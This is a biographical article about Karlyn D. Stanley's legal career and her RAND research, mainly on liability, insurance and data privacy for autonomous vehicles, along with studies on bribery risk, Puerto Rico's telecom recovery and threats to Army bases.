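# Karlyn D. Stanley: legal career and RAND research on autonomous vehicles and AI regulation

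## Who is Karlyn Stanley, and how did she come to RAND?

Karlyn D. Stanley is an American lawyer who works on technology policy at RAND, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy for governments and other sponsors. Her main subject is the law of autonomous vehicles (AVs), which can do some or all of the driving without a human. She has written on who pays when an AV crashes, how insurance might change and who may use the data the vehicle collects. She also led a RAND project that wrote short briefs on AI governance for congressional staff. The two subjects are closely related because AV software makes decisions on public roads that can kill people, so anyone who works on AV law has to ask who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

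### Legal career

*Karlyn Stanley*, an undated profile from a speakers' bureau, gives the fullest account of Stanley's career before RAND. Her RAND staff page, *Karlyn D. Stanley*, confirms her degrees and her jobs at the Justice Department and AT&T. Only the bureau's profile supports her clerkship, her time in India and the order of her jobs. Both pages are meant to present her well, so they are better evidence of the posts she held than of how much she achieved in them.

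Stanley earned a B.A. in political science, magna cum laude, from the University of Michigan and a J.D. from Catholic University's Columbus School of Law in Washington, D.C. She began her career as a law clerk to Fred B. Ugast, chief judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. She then became a trial attorney in the Fraud Section of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, where she prosecuted white-collar crime.

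She then joined AT&T as a senior attorney. RAND mentions high-profile regulatory litigation, but much of her job seems to have been explaining complicated telecommunications technology, and the law around it, to state and federal regulators and policymakers. She also had to work out which of their concerns a new technology really raised, so the job was similar to policy research.

She then became a partner in a Washington law firm. Her clients were young technology companies with new uses for mobile networks, and she took their policy questions to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, telephone and other communications in the United States. Some of these services sent identifiable patients' medical data to doctors over commercial networks. The bureau's profile dates her interest in the value and protection of personal data to this period, and she later took up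 the same subject for cars.

Her last job before RAND was in New Delhi, as director of legal services for a UK company, where she used what the profile calls "advanced technology" to provide legal services. She also saw every day how transportation, or the lack of it, affected people's lives and the economy. According to RAND's biography, she set up and ran technology practices at a national law firm and two international companies, which it does not name. Neither biography names the Washington firm or the UK company, or gives dates for any job before 2011.

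### Posts and teaching at RAND

Stanley joined RAND in 2011 as an adjunct senior researcher and turned to autonomous vehicles later. She first rode in a Google autonomous car in 2013, while working on *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers*, the RAND study she wrote with James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra and others. According to the profile *Karlyn Stanley*, she realized then that autonomous vehicles combined her long-term interests in technology, law and policy. The profile does not give her reason for joining RAND.

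Her title has changed several times. RAND's press release *Tool Created to Help Multinational Companies Assess Risk of Bribery* (November 2014) lists her as an adjunct senior researcher. The speaker list for *Driverless Cars and the Future of Transportation*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel that apparently took place in 2017, gives the same title and adds that she was a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. By July 2023 she was a senior policy analyst, according to *AV Laws Around the World* (2023), the page for a Transportation Research Board conference session where she surveyed AV law in selected countries. As of July 2026, her RAND staff page lists her as professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy. None of these biographies uses the title "senior policy researcher", though the 2014 and 2023 titles are similar.

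Stanley teaches a course on new and emerging technologies at the RAND School of Public Policy, formerly the Pardee RAND Graduate School. She is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, where she teaches a course on the ethical dilemmas those technologies raise. The RAND School dates from 1970 and offers master's and doctoral degrees. It is the only graduate program in the country based at a policy research organization, according to its *Public Policy Graduate Programs*.

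### Research outside vehicles and AI

RAND lists 33 items under Stanley's name, and some have nothing to do with cars. She wrote those with others, as she did nearly everything she has published there.

With the 2014 bribery study, Stanley returned to the field of white-collar crime. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and prosecutions under it had increased over the previous ten years. Companies protect themselves by training staff abroad, auditing foreign operations and checking the credentials of local vendors. How much of this they need to do in a country depends on how likely its officials are to demand a bribe. Stanley led RAND's part of a joint project with TRACE International to measure that risk. TRACE, an anti-bribery organization, also paid for the research.

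The result was an index, the TRACE Matrix. The researchers read the literature on corruption and interviewed US regulators, multinational companies, consulting firms, nonprofits and law firms about how businesses judge the risk. They then combined existing public data into a score for each country from 1 to 100, with higher scores for greater risk. Four things go into the score:

- how business and government interact
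- anti-bribery laws and their enforcement
- the transparency of government and the civil service
- the capacity of civil society, including the press, to keep watch on officials

In the first edition, Angola, Chad, Nigeria and Vietnam were among the ten riskiest countries, and Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States were among the ten safest.

*Business Bribery Risk Assessment* (Stanley, Loredo and colleagues, 2019), the edition that replaced the 2014 report, explains that companies had often relied on general corruption indexes. A company with poor information may do too little and break the law, or do too much and waste money. The new index lets a company see which factor drives a country's total score. The people who built it judged it an improvement on the older indexes, and the sponsor also distributes it.

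Stanley's work on Puerto Rico's hurricane recovery drew on her years in telecommunications. In September 2017, Hurricanes Irma and Maria knocked out most of the island's wireline, wireless and cable networks, and most residents could not make a call, get online or reach 911 for weeks or months. Congress required a recovery plan, and a federally funded research center that RAND runs for homeland security did the work. In *Recovery plan for the communications and information technology sector*, Cordova, Consaul and Stanley called for a network that could survive a disaster, keep government and emergency services running, and bring affordable broadband to the whole island.

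Cordova, Stanley and colleagues (2021) argued in *Building A Resilient Telecommunications Sector in Puerto Rico* that the hurricanes revealed how fragile the infrastructure already was. If so, rebuilding it as it was would have risked another collapse. The government of Puerto Rico adopted the plan's 33 courses of action for the sector, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion, a little over 2 percent of the $139 billion estimate for the island's whole recovery. In *Public-private Partnership for Building a Resilient Broadband Infrastructure in Puerto Rico*, Cordova and Stanley (2021) proposed that government and private companies build the networks in partnership, to speed up broadband and make the networks sturdier.

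The Army study similarly examined what happens to military bases in the United States when an enemy makes the systems around them fail. The Army wanted a catalog of new threats short of conventional attack. The researchers looked at Russia's use of cyberattacks and social media manipulation in Ukraine, and at the drones that the Islamic State and the Houthis in Yemen had flown past air defenses. They also reviewed Army doctrine and interviewed garrison commanders and officials from the Army, the Defense Department and Homeland Security.

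*The End of Sanctuary* (Loredo, Stanley and colleagues, 2020) found that no Army body was responsible for identifying and assessing such threats as a whole. The assessments that bases did carry out omitted many of them, including AI, smart city technology and disinformation on social media. They also considered threats one at a time, although a capable enemy would combine them, and covered only the base itself, although troops leave by public roads, railways and ports. The report proposed a six-step process that starts with spotting new threats and ends with war games. The team discussed it with experts at one installation and worked through an imagined drone attack. This was a fairly light check on whether the steps make sense, and the report recommended a pilot project.

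Stanley's military work and her work on vehicles overlapped at least once. In *Road Vehicle Automation*, a set of slides for a Canadian audience, Stanley (2016) described a RAND study of autonomous truck convoys for the US Army. Commercial developers wanted to save fuel and could count on good roads, but the Army wanted to protect soldiers on rough ground with little or no infrastructure, and commercial trucks would not meet all its needs.

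### Liability and the levels of automation

Stanley's work on AVs assumes some familiarity with tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible. After an ordinary car crash, the claim usually rests on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who looks at a phone and hits the car in front has been negligent. The injured person has to show that the driver was careless and that this led to the injury. This system focuses on the human driver, which suits the way crashes happen now, as Stanley attributed 90 percent of US accidents to human error.

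Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from a defective product. If a car hits the one in front because its brakes failed, the injured person may have a claim against the manufacturer. Strict liability does not depend on proving carelessness. Where it applies, the injured person has to show only that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer's inspectors were careful. The two often go together in American law, but some product liability claims against manufacturers still depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

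Automation upsets this arrangement because there may be no careless driver to sue. At the CFR panel, the chair asked Stanley who would be responsible if an AV crashed. She said that she and her co-authors foresaw that liability might shift from the driver to the manufacturer. The chair said the crash would be General Motors' fault and not his. Stanley did not go that far, and called it "the critical question" for the years ahead. She added that police, manufacturers, insurers and product liability lawyers would all investigate the cause of a crash, and that several of them would need the vehicle's data to find it.

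Automakers have long worried about liability. In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, had a plan that included radar-controlled automatic brakes and alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car. Stanley said the plan achieved little partly because of automakers' concern about liability, weak consumer support and the loss of its legal basis. She also listed automaker liability among the obstacles to AVs, and suggested that clearer liability standards might help.

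How far responsibility moves depends on how much of the driving the vehicle does. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 0, a human does all the driving. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road. A level 3 vehicle drives itself in some conditions, but the human must take over when it signals. A level 4 vehicle needs no human to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped district or fair weather. A level 5 vehicle drives itself everywhere, without such limits.

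People in the industry do not always use the scale strictly. Hans-Werner Kaas, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, said on the same CFR panel that level 4 vehicles still need a driver who can take back control, which is closer to level 3. The difference is large for liability. A crash at level 2 may well be the fault of a driver who stopped watching, but at level 4, within the vehicle's limits, the person in the front seat is in effect a passenger, and it is hard to say how they were careless. Level 3 is awkward because a crash can happen in the few seconds between the car's signal to take over and the driver taking the wheel.

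## What did Stanley, James Anderson and Nidhi Kalra advise on autonomous vehicles?

Stanley's first large study of AVs was with James Anderson, a lawyer, and Nidhi Kalra, a roboticist. They advised governments to allow AVs once they drive better than the average person, and to pass few new laws while the technology was changing quickly. They worried that carmakers' fear of lawsuits would delay a technology that could save many lives, but they did not recommend shielding carmakers from those lawsuits, at least not yet.

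Anderson directs the RAND Institute for Civil Justice and led the project. He has a law degree from Yale and represented prisoners on death row for ten years as a federal public defender, according to *James M. Anderson*, his profile at the American Law Institute (ALI), which publishes influential summaries of American law. He is also taking part in an ALI project on who should be liable for harm from AI systems, which ALI's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* dates to October 2024. Kalra has a Ph.D. in robotics from Carnegie Mellon. She led RAND's policy work on AVs and has testified about it at three congressional hearings, according to RAND's *Nidhi Kalra*. The other authors were Paul Sorensen, Constantine Samaras and Oluwatobi Oluwatola.

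RAND published their guide, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, in January 2014, and Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2016) revised it under the same title. The team reviewed existing research and interviewed 30 people for about an hour each between January and October 2013. Stanley took her ride in a Google car during this work. RAND funded the study with donations and fees earned on other projects, so no client had a stake in the findings.

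Many of the interviewees had a stake in the issue, because they came from carmakers, parts suppliers, insurers, technology and telecommunications companies, and government agencies. An executive at an industry association told the team that carmakers "will not shut up about liability". RAND's list includes lawyers for carmakers but no lawyers for injured people or consumer groups, so the interviews are good evidence of what the industry feared but weaker evidence that the fears were justified.

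### Who gets the benefits

The case for AVs starts with crashes. In 2011 the United States had more than 5.3 million of them, which injured more than 2.2 million people and killed 32,000. In 39 percent of the deaths, one of the drivers had been drinking. The RAND team cited an insurance industry estimate that fairly simple aids, such as collision warnings and blind-spot alerts, could prevent nearly a third of crashes and deaths if every car had them. They expected a car that drives whole trips by itself to prevent more. (That was level 4 on the federal scale they used, which had no level 5.)

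Such a car could also carry people who are blind, disabled or too young to drive. Smoother acceleration and braking would improve fuel economy by 4 to 10 percent. Cities might free up land downtown, because a car that can park itself does not need a space there. By one estimate, parking took up 31 percent of the space in the business districts of 41 large cities.

Many of the costs follow from the benefits. If people can work or sleep in the car, they may live farther from their jobs and drive more, which adds traffic. Cities would lose parking revenue and public transit would lose passengers. Taxi, truck and bus drivers could lose their jobs, and body shops and insurers would have less work because there would be fewer crashes. The authors could not tell whether congestion would rise or fall. They still judged that the benefits would outweigh the costs, but they based this on many separate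 estimates and asked for more precise ones.

The buyer of an AV pays for the technology, but much of the benefit goes to other people. The RAND team put the externalities of ordinary driving, meaning its costs to other people, at about 13 cents a mile, including 5.6 cents for congestion and 2.4 cents for accidents. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year therefore imposes about $1,300 of costs on others, including $240 from accidents. An AV that never crashed would save other people that $240 a year, but the buyer would receive none of it.

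A buyer would gain free time in traffic and pay less for insurance. But the sensors on many demonstration cars cost tens of thousands of dollars at the time, enough to double or triple the price of most cars. A buyer who counts only personal gains may well decide against buying one, even if the country would benefit overall. When Anderson presented the findings in March 2014, RAND's announcement, *"Self Driving" Vehicles* (2014), said that thousands of lives could be lost if adoption was slow. A subsidy could help, and a tax on miles driven could discourage the extra traffic, but the authors did not know enough to say how large either should be.

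### Why liability might slow AVs down

Stanley, Anderson and Kalra thought drivers had little to fear from the law. Fewer crashes mean lower premiums, and some European insurers already discounted premiums by 20 percent for cars that could stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead.

Carmakers, by contrast, may expect to be blamed for more crashes as their cars do more of the driving. People blame the driver for almost every crash now, but the RAND team pointed out that this is partly a convention. Fewer people would die if no car could go faster than 30 miles an hour, yet hardly anyone blames carmakers for selling faster ones. A company that expects to take over the blame from drivers may hold the technology back, or raise its price to cover future claims, which would lead fewer people to buy it.

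Stanley and her coauthors gave the example of an automatic brake that prevents 80 of every 100 crashes of a certain kind. Nobody sues over the 80 crashes that don't happen, but victims of the other 20, which would have happened anyway, can say the brake was defective because it did not work. If the carmaker leaves the brake out, all 100 crashes happen and drivers' insurers mostly pay for them. A carmaker that considers only its own liability would therefore leave the brake out, even though this makes the car more dangerous.

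This may matter less than it seems, because carmakers can insure themselves and add the cost to the price of the car. Suppose the 100 crashes cost drivers' insurers $10 million, and the brake would cut that to $2 million. Even if the carmaker pays the whole $2 million and raises its prices to cover it, drivers as a group are $8 million better off, before the cost of the brake itself. The benefit is less certain if buyers ignore the savings on insurance, or if juries award more against a large company than against a driver. Stanley, Anderson and Kalra made the general point that carmakers can pass on costs, and it is one reason they thought it too early to change the law.

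### An AV injures a pedestrian

Suppose an AV driving itself fails to brake for a woman crossing a city street and breaks her leg. She has $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The kind of claim she brings determines who pays and what she has to prove.

She could claim that the driver was negligent, and his insurer would pay if she proved that his carelessness caused her injury. That is easy to prove if the system required him to watch the road and he was reading his phone. But the RAND authors thought that if he was properly relying on the car to drive itself, there might be no driver at fault to sue.

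In the 12 states with no-fault insurance at the time, her own auto insurer would pay if she showed that the crash caused her losses. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless. If she has no car, the insurer of the car that hit her often pays instead. In return, she gives up the right to sue the driver unless her injury is serious enough. Some states set that threshold in dollars, often $5,000, and she is well past that. Others specify which kinds of injury qualify. Pennsylvania drivers who accept a limited right to sue can sue only over death, serious impairment of a body function or permanent serious disfigurement, and a broken leg that heals might not count.

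Her third option is a product liability claim against the carmaker, which would have to pay if she proved that a defect caused her injury. The easiest case is a manufacturing defect, such as a sensor cable cut at the factory. The carmaker is strictly liable because the car did not match its design. Strict liability in most states follows an older ALI rule written for buyers and users. The rule left open whether bystanders could claim, but courts have generally allowed them to.

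A design defect, such as every car of this model having trouble detecting people in dark clothes, is harder to prove. Some courts ask whether the car was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test could hurt carmakers if people expect too much of AVs. Many other courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Under ALI's newer rule, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She would probably need expert witnesses, and a design-defect suit costs more and takes longer than an ordinary crash claim.

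The carmaker would want the court to consider every crash its AVs had prevented, while the injured woman's lawyer would want it to consider only the decision that led to this one. The RAND authors imagined a system that prevents 70 percent of crashes, when more work would have raised that to 90 percent. That is much better than no system, but out of every 100 people who would have been hurt without it, 20 were still hurt because the company stopped early, and she may be one of them. If the court gives the company credit for the 70, the company has little reason to do the extra work. If the court looks only at the 20, the company may not sell the system at all.

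The pedestrian's own behavior could matter too. Once most cars brake automatically, people may step into the road expecting them to stop, just as they put an arm between closing elevator doors. The authors asked whether someone who does this in front of one of the few cars without automatic brakes should get compensation. Compensation would push carmakers to install the brakes, but it would also give pedestrians less reason to be careful.

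### The options and the test

The RAND team considered several ways to keep liability from delaying AVs.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test in court | Courts compare the expected costs of an AV with those of a car that a person drives | Carmakers may have less reason to choose the safest design |
| Federal limit on lawsuits | Congress limits carmakers' liability, as it did for nuclear power and vaccines | Victims may lose compensation, and Congress has to define which technology qualifies |
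| Federal preemption | Federal safety rules override state tort law | The technology changes faster than regulators can write rules |
| No-fault insurance | Victims claim from their own insurers | It has cost more than its supporters hoped, and may be politically unrealistic |
| Permanent human driver | The law treats a person as the driver even when the car is in control | It needs new legislation, and the person may have done nothing wrong |
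| Federal reinsurance | The government backs up insurers, as it did for terrorism after 2001 | It helps only if carmakers have trouble buying insurance |

Preemption would make the largest difference to the pedestrian, because a carmaker that followed the federal rule could block her claim under state law. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal rules barred a claim against Honda over a missing air bag, but in 2011 it ruled 8–0 that a claim against Mazda over a missing shoulder belt could go ahead. The authors concluded that the Court would be cautious about preemption unless Congress asked for it clearly. Federal regulators also did not yet know what to require of an AV. In TalksOnLaw's *James Anderson*, Anderson described the general problem as "being confident enough that you've got it right".

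Of these options, the team preferred the cost-benefit test, mainly because courts were already using versions of it and it required no new law. They advised states to hold off on AV legislation, since different rules in each state could make it impossible to use the same car across the country. But they suggested that states review their distracted driving laws, which might conflict with the screens and communications systems in AVs. They also raised a question from Stanley's old field. The FCC was considering whether to let other wireless devices share radio frequencies it had reserved for cars, and several interviewees feared interference.

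Their general test was that governments should permit and encourage AVs "if and when" they are superior to average human drivers. If governments demanded near perfection instead, people would die in ordinary crashes during the wait. They admitted that the test takes judgment, because an AV may be better than a person in one respect and worse in another. Another difficulty is that the average includes drunk drivers, so an AV could pass the test and still be more dangerous than a sober, careful person. Such an AV would make the public safer overall but put a careful driver who switched to it at greater risk.

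### The case against easing carmakers' liability

The strongest opposing case came from Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit. In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, Rosenfield (2017) was answering insurers and carmakers, but his argument also applies to some of RAND's options. He wrote that AVs would share the road with human drivers for many years, creating new risks from software errors, hacking and damaged sensors. These risks are a reason to keep strict liability, because a company that has to pay for the harm its product does has a reason to fix it. A public trial also reveals what went wrong, which companies may not volunteer. Tesla had denied responsibility for two deaths involving its Autopilot software. Rosenfield also had little confidence in American carmakers' record on safety, because there were 801 vehicle recalls in 2014, the most ever at the time.

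The RAND authors had already accepted much of this. They wrote that tort law compensates victims, gives companies a reason to make safer products, and lets injured people prove that someone wronged them. They doubted that weakening tort law was the best way to subsidize AVs. They advised waiting to see whether liability became an obstacle, and letting courts take into account the crashes that AVs prevent.

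Rosenfield's argument is convincing against a cap on liability. A cap could leave the woman with the broken leg to pay for a benefit that goes to everyone else. The cost-benefit test has a milder form of the same weakness, since a carmaker that wins because of its good overall record pays her nothing. A subsidy seems fairer, because taxpayers would pay for the public benefit and the carmaker would still pay for the injury.

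### The 2017 insurance workshop

On July 14, 2017, RAND's Institute for Civil Justice held a workshop in San Francisco with a wider group than those interviewed for the guide. Lawyers for injured people and consumer representatives joined insurers, reinsurers, defense lawyers, carmakers and regulators. Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, including Stanley and Jamie Morikawa, published the proceedings in 2018 as *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*.

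The interests represented at the workshop conflicted. One published conclusion was that carmakers would hesitate to admit fault after a crash because they have powerful brands to protect. That would make it harder for a pedestrian to prove a defect. Insurers wanted data from AVs to judge risks and set prices, and they worried about hackers. Another conclusion was that carmakers and insurers needed to understand the AI in these vehicles and explain its decisions to consumers.

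The most contentious conclusion was about California. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, restricts what auto insurers can charge and gives most weight to the motorist's own safety record. Anderson and colleagues reported that AVs might be difficult to insure there unless the law changed. A driver's record is little help in predicting how safely a car will drive itself. Rosenfield had called the supposed difficulty an excuse. He argued that insurers had spent almost thirty years trying to weaken Proposition 103, and that AVs were their latest argument. He believed people would still need its protection because they would still own, maintain and sometimes drive their cars.

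The workshop participants requested research on many questions, including whether consumers would trust AVs and how they would use them, whether an AV should drive differently in regions with different driving habits, and what the industry could learn from aviation and nuclear engineering. They also wanted studies of cybersecurity and privacy, of who needs AV data, and of how far AVs would change insurance coverage. Stanley later worked on several of these questions.

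### How the forecasts have held up

In 2014 the RAND authors reported predictions that driverless vehicles would be on the market in five to 20 years (2019 to 2034). Most of their interviewees expected the first AVs on sale to share the driving with a person. By 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was selling rides in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and a few other American cities. Driverless cars arrived within the predicted period, but as taxis in limited areas. In 2017 Rosenfield had thought that ride services would probably be the first to use driverless cars.

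The safety evidence has also improved. The guide could cite only Google's 500,000 miles without a crash caused by the automation. By the guide's own national figures, human drivers crash about once in that distance, so Google's record was encouraging but proved little. Waymo's researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This supports the guide's main forecast, although Waymo has an interest in the result.

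Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the 2011 rate of 11 deaths per billion miles, one death occurs about every 90 million miles, so a fleet has to drive several hundred million miles before its death rate is informative. Kalra was the lead author of a 2016 RAND study on how many miles AVs would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable.

Insurers now describe liability much as the guide did. Insurance Times' *Industry experts warn autonomous vehicles are creating major uncertainty* (2026) reported that speakers at a British insurance conference that year said risk was moving from drivers to software developers and carmakers. Jack Hoy of the motor insurer ERS called this "the biggest shift" in decades. Insurers have traditionally set prices by a driver's age, occupation and history, but Hoy expected the risks to look more like those of a product.

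## What did her later studies find about data, insurance and foreign law?

Stanley's later studies found that American privacy law only partly covered the data from cars, and that most experts expected existing auto insurance to work for autonomous vehicles (AVs). She and her coauthors also found that several other countries wanted insurers to pay victims quickly and dispute fault afterward. Britain has since developed a detailed body of AV law based on that approach. The United States still relies mostly on state law written for human drivers.

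### Who may use a car's data

Stanley was the principal author of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Data Privacy Considerations for Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2015), which she wrote with Jason Wagner. Connected vehicles exchange data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. The study was part of a series for Texas policymakers, and a companion report covered liability.

Stanley and Wagner drew on an industry list of seven kinds of vehicle data, and *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (Stanley, Grisé and Anderson, 2020) used the same list five years later. The most sensitive kind is personal data, such as passwords, phone numbers, biometrics, and records of where people go and how they drive. Cars also hold music and other entertainment, emissions and safety data for official inspections, codes that help a mechanic find a fault, and the manufacturer's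 own software. GPS and radar produce data that a connected car sends to other vehicles or to the roadside. Carmakers, lawyers and insurers use the seventh kind, forensic data, to work out what happened in a crash. Police may want it too, since a car can hold evidence of a crime.

American privacy law had separate protections for particular types of data, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. The seven measures that Texas legislators introduced in their 2015 session to protect personally identifiable information were similarly narrow. Some covered a group of people, such as juveniles, and others covered a situation, such as the use of location data in search warrants.

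That is awkward for cars, because one trip can produce several types of data at once. A drive to a cancer clinic creates a location record that reveals something about the driver's health, but a medical records law applies to the clinic and probably not to the carmaker.

### Who took part in the insurance study

Stanley led the 2020 study, working with Michelle Grisé and James Anderson to examine whether American auto insurance would have to change for vehicles at levels 4 and 5. They reviewed the literature and invited 38 participants to interviews, and three declined. Between October 2018 and June 2019 they interviewed 43 experts from 35 organizations by phone. They asked everyone the same set of questions, with room to go further into whatever each person knew best.

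The group was broader than the one RAND interviewed in 2013. It included insurers such as State Farm and Liberty Mutual; the carmakers Ford, General Motors and Tesla; Uber; and the AV start-up Zoox. Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America and lawyers for injured people also took part, as did regulators and insurance experts from the UK, Australia, Canada and Japan.

The main finding was that the existing system should be flexible enough to adapt. In 17 of 26 American interviews, the experts said it would do so without significant change in the foreseeable future. In five others, they expected significant change but could not say when. In three, they expected it at level 4 automation, and in one, at level 3. Stanley and colleagues concluded that it was too early for radical reform. Her slides for a 2016 talk in Canada had similarly warned that premature regulation could halt the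 technology's evolution.

The 26 interviews are good evidence of what companies were planning and where they disagreed. They can't show which system would pay victims fastest or cost least, since there was almost no claims history for AVs. The authors acknowledged that nobody could model the risks of future AVs well. Insurers also have an obvious interest in predicting that insurance will survive. The American Insurance Association, a trade group, and the insurer Travelers helped pay for the study, and both supplied experts for it. Some carmakers made the same prediction, which lends it some support, although they too had reasons to prefer a system in which drivers' insurers pay first.

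### Why the blame may shift slowly

Besides using interviews, Stanley and colleagues examined the usual justifications for tort law and asked who would be responsible under each when software does the driving.

Three justifications for tort liability favor holding the manufacturer of a level 4 vehicle liable for a crash. The first is deterrence. Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar, argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply. In an ordinary car that is arguably the driver, but a person riding in a level 4 vehicle has no control over how it brakes or turns. The second is that a wrongdoer has a moral duty to repair the harm, and it is hard to see what wrong the passenger did. The third is compensation, and many drivers carry too little insurance to pay for a serious injury.

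When companies own and run fleets of these vehicles, it is less clear who should pay first after a crash. If an operator sends its cars out in a snowstorm they were not designed for, the operator could have prevented the crash most easily. If it follows the manufacturer's instructions and a car crashes anyway, the manufacturer is the better candidate to pay. But a fleet operator usually has to carry far more insurance than a private driver, so victims may be well protected if the operator pays first.

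The authors expected the shift to be gradual. Police in the United States record more than 6.3 million crashes a year, and insurers settle most claims with rules of thumb, such as blaming the car that hits another from behind. Insurers have claims adjusters, arbitrators and arrangements with body shops. Carmakers have nothing comparable and would not want to handle every claim for minor damage. Owners would still need cover for hail, theft and falling branches.

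An insurer that has paid a claim can recover the money from whoever was responsible, a right called subrogation. Suppose an AV's software fails and the car does $8,000 of damage to another vehicle. The AV owner's insurer pays for the damage and then claims the money from the carmaker. The other driver never has to prove that the software was defective, but the carmaker may still bear the cost. If this happens often, insurance should get cheaper and cars more expensive.

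Most of the experts said subrogation, through which an insurer recovers what it has paid on a claim from the party legally responsible, would continue as before. The main finding is therefore less conservative than it sounds, because a driver could deal with the same insurer in the same way while much of the money came from a new source.

### The alternatives

The researchers asked about four other ways to insure AVs. The table gives the views from 22 American interviews.

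| System | Who pays the injured person first | Likely to succeed | Unlikely | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National no-fault | A federal compensation program | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| State no-fault | Usually the person's own insurer | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Manufacturer self-insurance | The carmaker, from money it sets aside | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Fleet insurance | The fleet owner or its insurer | 14 | 0 | 8 |

A national no-fault system would resemble the program Congress created in 1986 for people injured by childhood vaccines. Before suing, a claimant must file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims and show that the injured person received a listed vaccine. A court official called a special master then decides on compensation.

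Nobody interviewed thought this likely for AVs. It would need an act of Congress, and AVs cause more varied injuries than vaccines do. The main objection was that it would be a "shield for irresponsible vehicle developers". A company that doesn't have to pay for the injuries its cars cause has less reason to make them safer.

That objection is strong only if the compensation program cannot recover money from the carmaker. Stanley and colleagues described a proposal by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin that avoids the problem. Congress would make manufacturers responsible for bodily injuries arising from the operation of their AVs, under one national rule. Another scholar, Mark Geistfeld, proposed exempting a manufacturer from future tort liability if presale testing showed its AV to be at least twice as safe as a conventional car. His proposal rewards safety up to that threshold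 but gives manufacturers less reason to exceed it.

Under state no-fault insurance, the pedestrian in the earlier example would not have to find out which component failed. Some carmakers liked the idea, and one interviewee called it "remarkably good". Insurers pointed to its record of fraud and high premiums. Others feared that it would let carmakers avoid responsibility, which may partly explain why some carmakers liked it.

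A manufacturer that self-insures sets money aside for losses. It might also sell insurance to its customers, as Tesla began to do in 2019, or include it in the price of the car. That could reassure buyers, and the manufacturer has the best data on how its cars behave. But it would need licenses in 50 states and a way to handle claims, unless it bought or hired an insurance company. In 17 of the 22 interviews, the experts gave no view on the idea, so the lack of opposition in the table means little.

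Fleet insurance was the most popular option because it already exists for taxis, limousines and company cars. Most interviewees also expected AVs to arrive in fleets, since they would be too expensive for most people to buy and maintain. One manufacturer said fleets were the only realistic way to get AVs on the road within five to ten years, but another thought it was too early to settle on any business model. The growth of Waymo's taxi service has so far supported the majority's expectation that AVs would arrive in fleets.

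One interviewee said that a person who rides in a fleet vehicle "gives up rights", and the authors gave the example of a clause that sends disputes to arbitration instead of court. They called for more research on this and on whether fleets would make the public more or less willing to accept AVs.

### New costs and new risks

The price of insurance may change even if the system of insurance stays the same. Sensors often sit behind the bumper or in the windshield, where small collisions damage them. One interviewee said that a low-speed crash in a parking lot could cost more to repair than the car was worth. A manufacturer said that fewer crashes would offset the more expensive repairs. An insurer disagreed, but neither had the claims data to settle the question.

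Insurers can cover thousands of drivers partly because the drivers do not all crash on the same day, but hackers could attack many cars at once. The experts expected cybersecurity cover to be expensive, though insurers were confident they could provide it.

Software updates reduce that risk if people install them. Under the British approach, an owner who deliberately refuses an update may bear part of the blame for a crash. American insurance experts thought this was too much to expect of ordinary owners. Fleets have an advantage because a company can update all its cars on a schedule.

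Some AVs also have a remote operator, a person who watches the vehicle from elsewhere. Some companies' operators only supply information, while others can take over the driving. Most experts thought existing law was enough to determine who was liable for an operator's mistake, but Stanley and colleagues found it unclear whether the operator would count as a driver.

### The quarrel over crash data

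The sharpest disagreement was between insurers and manufacturers over data. As at the 2017 workshop, insurers wanted AV data, which they said they needed to pay claims as well as to judge risks. The manufacturers had the data and were reluctant to share it. One manufacturer called insurers "data hungry", and another said it was "way premature" for insurers to have the data.

The first recommendation of the 2020 study was that insurers, manufacturers and others should agree on how to collect and share AV data. Insurers would benefit from this and had helped pay for the research, but the case for it does not depend on their interests. Injured people would also benefit if their claims were not delayed for months while companies argued over who was driving.

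The Insurance Bureau of Canada, the industry's trade association, had proposed that manufacturers hand over 11 items of data after a crash, including the time and place, the car's speed, whether it was driving itself, and when a person last touched the controls. A Canadian expert told the RAND team that none of this was proprietary and that a court would order its release anyway. In Japan, a draft safety standard from late 2019 would have required AVs to record certain data and keep it for six months.

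Drivers seemed less worried than manufacturers. In a 2018 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, 74 percent said they would definitely or probably share their vehicle data, including video. But people may feel differently about sharing data to improve a car than about giving their insurer a record of where they have been. The 2020 report noted that personal information complicates data sharing and left the question for later research, so the privacy gaps Stanley and Wagner described in 2015 remained.

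### Paying the victim first

The RAND team chose to study the UK, Australia, Canada and Japan because their insurance systems prioritize compensating injured people. None of the four countries favored product liability suits as the main way to get compensation.

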